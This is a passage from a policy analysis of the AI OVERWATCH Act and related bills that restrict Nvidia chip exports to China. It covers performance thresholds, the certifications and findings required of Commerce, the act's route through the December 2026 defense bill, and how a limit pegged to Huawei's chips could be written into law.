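The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) is less strict about older chips. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in April with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other senators. In June Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, offered a similar text as an amendment to the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

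Both versions divide chips by when they first went on sale. For chips on the market by January 1, 2026, the ban starts at a TPP of 21,000, the same figure as in the January rule, or at a density of 21. For later chips, it starts at a TPP of 4,800, or at 2,400 for a chip of ordinary density. Many slower chips would need a license, including the H20 and any others with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more.

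The H200 could still go to China with a license, since it is an older chip and below both limits. But Nvidia could not sell China a new chip designed to be slightly faster than Huawei's. A chip 10 percent better than the 910C would have nearly three times the TPP at which the ban on new chips starts. An H200 that Nvidia slowed to the same level would probably count as new too, although the text has no provision for slower versions of old chips.

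| Chip | SAFE Chips Act | AI OVERWATCH Act | SCALE Act, with the 910C as reference and every limit applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Outside the ban | License possible | Banned |
| H200 | Banned | License possible | Banned |
| B30A | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| New chip 10 percent better than the 910C | Banned | Banned | License possible |

The AI OVERWATCH Act would permit one chip that is 32 percent faster than Huawei's 910C but ban another that is 10 percent faster, because of their release dates. That makes sense if the aim is to stop Nvidia from designing chips around the limit, as it did with the H20. It also means the best chip China may buy never improves. If Huawei keeps to its roadmap, its 970 will exceed the 21,000 limit by about half.

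The ban also doesn't limit memory. Nvidia could build a new chip that computes as slowly as the H20 but has the fast memory of its Rubin chips, giving it five and a half times the 950DT's memory bandwidth. Under the ban, BIS could either license that chip or refuse to, while the SAFE Chips Act would require it to refuse.

### The certification on computing power

Before BIS could license an older or slower chip, it would have to send Congress the application and a set of certifications, then wait 30 days, or 60 days for most applications sent in the summer. BIS would have to certify, among other things, that the sale will not adversely affect America's advantage over the buyer's country in "total nationally installed processing power capacity."

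Read strictly, this certification would block almost every sale, making it stricter than Moolenaar's 10 percent cap. Suppose the United States has computing power equal to 20 million H100s and China has 2 million. Selling China 100,000 H200s would reduce the American lead from 10 to 1 to about 9.5 to 1. BIS could honestly sign only if the imports replaced Chinese chips of equal power, and hardly any would during a shortage.

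An official who wanted to approve the sale could instead compare the lead before and after it. If American companies installed another 2 million H100-equivalents in the same months and China added nothing else, the lead would rise to about 10.5 to 1 despite the sale. The bill doesn't specify a ratio, a baseline, or a unit for measuring the national totals. The House amendment does use aggregate TPP elsewhere, to limit how much of their computing power certain American companies may keep abroad.

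The words "nationally installed" settle two questions that Moolenaar's letter left open. The H200s in Hong Kong warehouses would not count as China's until someone installed them, and chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia would not count at all.

BIS would also have to send Congress a technical assessment of how each sale affects American leadership in AI models, cloud services and chips. The director of national intelligence could attach a different assessment.

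Mast's amendment would let Congress act on these documents by enacting a joint resolution within the waiting period to stop a sale. The president would have to sign the resolution, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override a veto, so a president who wanted the sale could usually protect it. The Senate's April text has the waiting period but no provision for a resolution.

### The required finding on Chinese production

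Both versions would require Commerce to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" with several other agencies. In the House amendment, the strategy must include an assessment, for fiscal years 2026 and 2027, of how many AI chips China makes and how capable they are, and a comparison with US and allied chips. Where feasible, it must also include an estimate of what China could do in AI using only its own chips, built with its own machines and parts.

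The amendment would also require officials to address the dependence argument by determining whether China would "cease or reduce its efforts" to make and use its own chips if its companies could get American ones.

The answer is probably no, since Beijing was paying for a domestic industry long before the export controls. But the question is loosely worded. If Huawei sold fewer chips while the government spent just as much, officials could call that a reduction or not. The question also covers all the chips in the amendment at once, from the H20 to Nvidia's newest, although the answer might differ between them. A more useful question would have been how many fewer chips China would make for every 100 American chips sold.

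BIS could issue licenses whatever the finding was, but a finding that sales hold back Chinese production would make the certification on computing power easier to sign. Commerce would lead the work on both documents, so it would have a reason to reach that finding if it wanted to approve sales.

The strategy has no due date, but any delay by Commerce would prolong a halt on licenses for these chips. The amendment would cancel all existing licenses and make BIS reject every new application within one business day, until 14 days after Congress received the strategy.

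### The defense bill in December 2026

Congressional leaders agreed to pass the AI OVERWATCH Act this year as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Their agreement does not include the SAFE Chips Act.

The Senate Armed Services Committee reported the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) in June. In July, Banks announced in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Senator Jim Banks, 2026) that his bill would be included in it. But Democrats voted that same day against starting debate because they opposed the Iran war and the package's cost, according to a news item that Banks reposted as *Tech* (2026). The committee's chairman complained in *Chairman Wicker Issues Statement on the NDAA* (Senator Roger Wicker, 2026) that the delay also held up 86 amendments, including some on chips.

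By mid-October, the full House had passed its defense bill, while the Senate still had only the committee's version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Reports then emerged about Jensen Huang and a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. House Speaker Mike Johnson described a "developing consensus" for limiting exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

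On December 3, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the chip provisions needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The package also includes a bill on tracking exported chips and one on chipmaking machines. The same day, Scott's committee questioned Jensen Huang, who is again Nvidia's chief executive after a brief absence, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Nvidia may have stopped resisting, since Banks told Huang that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against Banks's bill and that Huang now said he supported it.

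Congressional leaders had not released the final text when Faisal wrote on December 4, and the published descriptions leave two important points open.

It is unclear how long the ban would last. Faisal, relying partly on Bloomberg, describes a ban on Blackwell-class chips lasting at least 18 months. Mast's June text has no end date, but BIS would have to wait 24 months after the strategy arrives before changing the limits. An earlier House version set that wait at 18 months, according to a summary by the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk. So the 18 months may be the time before BIS can loosen the ban, and the ban would continue after that unless BIS acted. But Banks wrote in July that his bill "extends" the president's policy for 18 months, which sounds more like an expiry date.

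It is also unclear whether the certification on computing power survived. In his July summary, Banks listed certifications about American supply, foundry capacity, the rules on buyers and uses, and remote access to chips, but not China's total computing power. If negotiators dropped that certification, the final law may contain little that depends on what China has.

### What a China-relative law would have to add

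BIS could apply part of Moolenaar's idea under the AI OVERWATCH Act without further legislation. The act doesn't require BIS to approve any license, so BIS could deny licenses for every chip more than 10 percent better than Huawei's best. This would work only for chips on sale by January 2026. Once the waiting period ended, BIS could also rewrite the limits each year to follow Chinese chips, if a majority of the agencies on its export policy committee agreed. The next administration could stop doing so just as easily.

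To make the practice binding, Congress would have to replace the 21,000 figure with a formula. It would have to drop the lower limit for new chips, because Nvidia would need new designs to match each year's limit. It would also have to decide who assesses China's chips, when the assessment is due, what happens if it isn't done, and how much of the evidence stays secret.

The SCALE Act names the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence as assessors. A law should also specify whose view prevails if they disagree. Congress might not want the view of the current commerce secretary, Lutnick, to prevail, given that Scott's committee has authorized a subpoena in case he fails to appear on December 17, according to Mollman and Feldman. The AI OVERWATCH Act offers a starting point because it lets the director file a separate assessment. Congress could let the lower of two competing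 limits apply until the agencies agree.

The law would need to leave several months between the date Commerce publishes a new limit and the date it takes effect, because Nvidia cannot redesign a chip in a week. It would also have to protect licenses granted under the previous limit. The AI OVERWATCH Act would cancel existing licenses once. If Congress did that every year, no Chinese company could plan a data center around American chips.

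If the assessment is late, the law could keep last year's limit, stop all sales or switch to a fixed number. Keeping the old limit would let officials who liked it delay indefinitely. Stopping all sales would press a department that wants exports to finish the assessment, but a department that opposes them could block them by doing nothing. A reasonable compromise would keep the old limit for 90 days and then switch to a fixed number written into the law. The same default could apply when the agencies have only low confidence in their estimate.

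Secrecy is less of a problem for each chip's performance than for the national total. Nvidia has to know the limit, and the limit reveals the reference chip's performance, but Huawei publishes those specifications anyway. The sensitive evidence concerns how many chips China makes and where their parts come from. Commerce could put that evidence in a classified annex, which a companion amendment on chip security in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) already allows for one of its reports. Under Mast's amendment, a resolution to block a sale could name only the chips, their number and the buyer, which would similarly protect company secrets.

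A published quota would reveal more. Suppose Commerce capped China's total at 10 percent of an American total of 20 million H100-equivalents. If it then announced that China could import 200,000 more, anyone could calculate that Commerce put China's current total at 1.8 million. Beijing could compare that with its own records and learn how much smuggling the United States had missed. Commerce could round the quota or keep it secret, but then exporters would not know how much they could sell.

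Companies would also have little chance to challenge the evidence. Both bills would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary court review. If Nvidia believed Commerce had chosen the wrong reference chip, it would probably have to persuade Commerce or Congress to change it, without seeing the production figures behind the choice.
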